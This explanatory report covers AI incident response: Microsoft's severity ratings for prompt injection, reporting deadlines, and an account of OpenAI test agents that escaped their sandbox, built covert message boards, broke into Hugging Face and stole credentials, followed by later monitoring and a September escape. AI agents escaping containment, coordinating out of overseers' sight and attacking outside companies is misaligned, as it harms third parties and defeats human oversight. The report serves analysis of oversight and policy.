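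### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft publishes the severity ratings it uses for security flaws in AI systems, such as prompt injection and membership inference. The ratings run from Low to Critical and depend mainly on what an attacker could achieve, but staff also consider how easy the attack is.

| Flaw | What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, with no action by the victim | Steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges | Critical |
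| Prompt injection, with at least one click by the victim | The same | Important |
| Membership inference, confidential training data | Find out whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Membership inference, general or public training data | The same | Low |

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, as in the email example. The fault is Critical because the victim cannot avoid it by being careful. Membership inference reveals only that a record was in the training data. This matters little if the data came from public websites, but it matters more if the model was trained on a psychiatric clinic's files, because it then reveals that someone was a patient.

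Microsoft's staff decide only whether a report of harmful content is in scope and do not rate its severity. The list of content problems includes both help with chemical weapons and offensive language. The company says it works this way "at this stage".

Security ratings are a poor fit for harmful content. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced the ratings in 2023. Microsoft does not count a manipulated answer as a security flaw if it appears only to the attacker. That makes sense when someone tricks a chatbot into insulting them, but instructions for making a nerve agent also appear only to the person who asked for them. A security score would rank this case below a leaked email address, because the attacker has stolen no data and entered nobody's account, and the eventual victims may never have used the system.

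Keeping content reports separate avoids that mistake, and Microsoft does consider whether the information about weapons is already public. But because content reports have no rating, researchers cannot tell which ones its staff will handle first. Whoever rated them would have to estimate what a person could do with the model's answer, and a security engineer may not know enough chemistry or biology to judge.

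### Legal deadlines

Developers must also report some incidents to the authorities, and the deadline depends on the kind of harm.

| Rule | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2025, for developers that sign it |
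| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2027 |

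Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for these systems, so the dates in the table are later than the original date of August 2026.

Reporting deadlines shorten as severity rises, but they also depend on whether a prompt report could prevent further harm. Under both European rules, a developer has ten days to report a death but only two to report a disabled power grid. An early warning about the grid may help other operators protect themselves. California's 24-hour rule follows the same reasoning, because it applies while someone can still prevent the injury.

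Reporting deadlines generally run from when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. Under the European code, they run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, nine days after it began. If the code covered the incident, the five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have ended on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began.

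California's law might not have required a report. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in injured nobody. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' behaviour qualified.

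### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
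| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and the on-call responders advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the compromised software service offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
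| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

After the alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using a shared service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but they misjudged how serious this was. The agents had not yet broken into an outside company, so a rating based on damage already done would have been low. If staff had rated the activity by what the agents might do next, they could have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

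Another team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders handling the outage on 5 July did not know how important it was. They blocked the known route and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages but did not change the agents. While the first board was in use, OpenAI had trained the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, and its agents soon found a different way to build another board.

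Hugging Face had to end the attack without OpenAI's help. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it did so two days after detecting the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Three days later OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials it had already replaced.

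Hugging Face's public notices show why a first notice should be quick and open to correction. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes how the company reported limited access on 16 July, added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, and later corrected the length of the attack and its account of which outside parties were involved. Waiting for the final version would have left customers without a warning for two weeks. The European rules accept an incomplete first report.

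Most of what outsiders know about the failed triage comes from OpenAI. The company commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the decision of 27 June or the response after 19 July.

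### What OpenAI paused

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off most of the research environment's outside connections and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July, staff shut down one more version they had missed from the same family.

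A developer can stop a model quickly only if it knows everywhere the model is running. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

OpenAI also paused work on models other than the one that had caused the damage. It announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. These wider pauses were reasonable because other models used the same faulty infrastructure and monitoring.

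### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI then extended its monitoring to many more training runs and tests. According to Business Today, detectors look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity, other models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether to call a person. OpenAI can therefore run the lighter checks on everything and the more intensive ones only on suspicious activity.

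OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. On 27 June, the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could establish that the alarm was false.

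An hour can still be too long. On 11 July, agents shared stolen credentials on their message board only 29 minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face. The rule is useful mainly if the alarm comes earlier, such as when an agent first leaves its test environment.

OpenAI says that its new monitors would have caught the July incident. When the company ran them on the July records, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour in those records. The replay shows that the monitors would catch a repeat of the incident, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch something new.

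The monitors also depend partly on what models write while reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that text.

Monitoring of customers' own systems is uneven. OpenAI can automatically stop some requests that software developers send to its models, but in other cases it only sends an alert, according to its *Misalignment monitoring*. It does not apply this monitoring to requests through Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces, though other safety checks still run. In July OpenAI described a monitor that pauses an agent's session and lets the user continue if the alarm was false. The pause helps an honest user whose agent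 has strayed, but a user who wants the agent to do harm can approve the next step.

### The September incident

On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. OpenAI says its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
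| Time from escape to an alert that led staff to the cause | 11 days (8 to 19 July) | Within 15 minutes |
| Known result | Break-in at Hugging Face | Limited internet access |
| What OpenAI paused | The models involved, then two weeks of training on models intended for release | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days |

The 15 minutes, the three minutes and the replay results are the company's own figures. Even if they are exact, one detected escape is weak evidence of how often the monitors work. At the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, one success in one attempt is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%. Escapes that nobody noticed would not appear in the record. The September escape may also have been easier to detect, since there is no sign that it involved hundreds of agents cooperating.

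The clearer improvement is in how OpenAI used the pause. In July the cyber evaluations resumed two days after staff opened the incident, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. In September, before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The company acknowledges in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing the flaws and blocking internet access.

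Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also searched old records after July, found unauthorised activity by its agents, and has informed more than 100 organisations about it.

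### Threats from individual users

A developer may also learn that a user is planning violence. Automated tools flag the conversation, reviewers read it, and staff decide whether to restrict the account, close it or contact the police.

OpenAI went through these steps before the Tumbler Ridge shooting but failed to prevent it. Harrison Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the company's tools flagged the future attacker's account in June 2025 for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The leaders declined and closed the account, but the user opened another and killed eight people in February 2026. Closing an account ends the conversations on it, but may also leave the company unable to see what the person does next.

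The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him either, and the staff interviewed knew of no violence by him since. A reviewer reading both accounts in 2025 might not have been able to tell which user would go on to kill someone.

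Mint reports that OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 police referrals a year at the time. In the third quarter of 2026, it made more than 200. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, more than 26 times the top of that earlier range, while its weekly users grew by only about half. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The increase shows that OpenAI has become more willing to report people, but it doesn't show whether the company is reporting the right people.

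Suppose one in ten of the 200 referrals concerns someone who would otherwise have carried out an attack. Now suppose the company refers ten times as many people, and the share falls to one in 50 because the added cases are less clear.

| | 200 referrals | 2,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Real attackers | 20 | 40 |
| People referred wrongly | 180 | 1,960 |

Each additional attacker found means 89 more wrong referrals. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting. But a wrong referral, besides leading to an awkward conversation with an officer, shows the police what someone wrote in private, perhaps in a story or during a mental health crisis. OpenAI's legal team argued for more privacy, and the company warned that officers arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family. People who hear of such visits may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts,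 and then neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can direct them to help.

Staff can act on weaker evidence when the measures are milder, because mistakes do less harm. A novelist whose conversation is cut off by mistake suffers far less than one who gets a visit from the police. OpenAI announced several milder measures on 30 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will give under-18s less practical information about weapons. The company also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs.

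In self-harm cases, the person in danger is usually the one whose privacy is at stake. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The following month Sam Altman said the company would try to reach the parents of a suicidal teenager, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı* reports that OpenAI has since expanded its parental alerts, which covered signs of self-harm, to include violations involving violence. Parents can often help sooner than the police, but an alert can also endanger a teenager whose parent is causing the distress.

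OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report should make the policy easier to judge. It will cover the second half of 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). The most useful figures would be the share of referrals that the police found credible and the number of attackers whom OpenAI had flagged but not reported, neither of which can be worked out from the total number of referrals.

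### What a developer cannot take back

Containment works best on what the developer still controls. OpenAI could restrict access to the research model behind the July break-in because it had never published the weights. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have warned people but could not have withdrawn the copies.

Stolen information is harder to contain than a model on the company's own servers. Hugging Face made its stolen passwords and keys useless by replacing them, but it could not do the same for the four private code repositories that the agents downloaded. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Deleting the dataset does not delete any copies that others have made, and if a developer later trains a model on a copy, the evaluation may no longer measure what that model can do.

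A chatbot's answer is hard to take back. If staff discover that a jailbreak produced useful instructions for a weapon, they can repair the filter and close the account, but the user still has the instructions. Staff can then search the logs for others who received the same answer and warn the police or health authorities. Both steps depend on records, so a company that deletes conversations quickly to protect privacy also loses its means of finding out who has the instructions.
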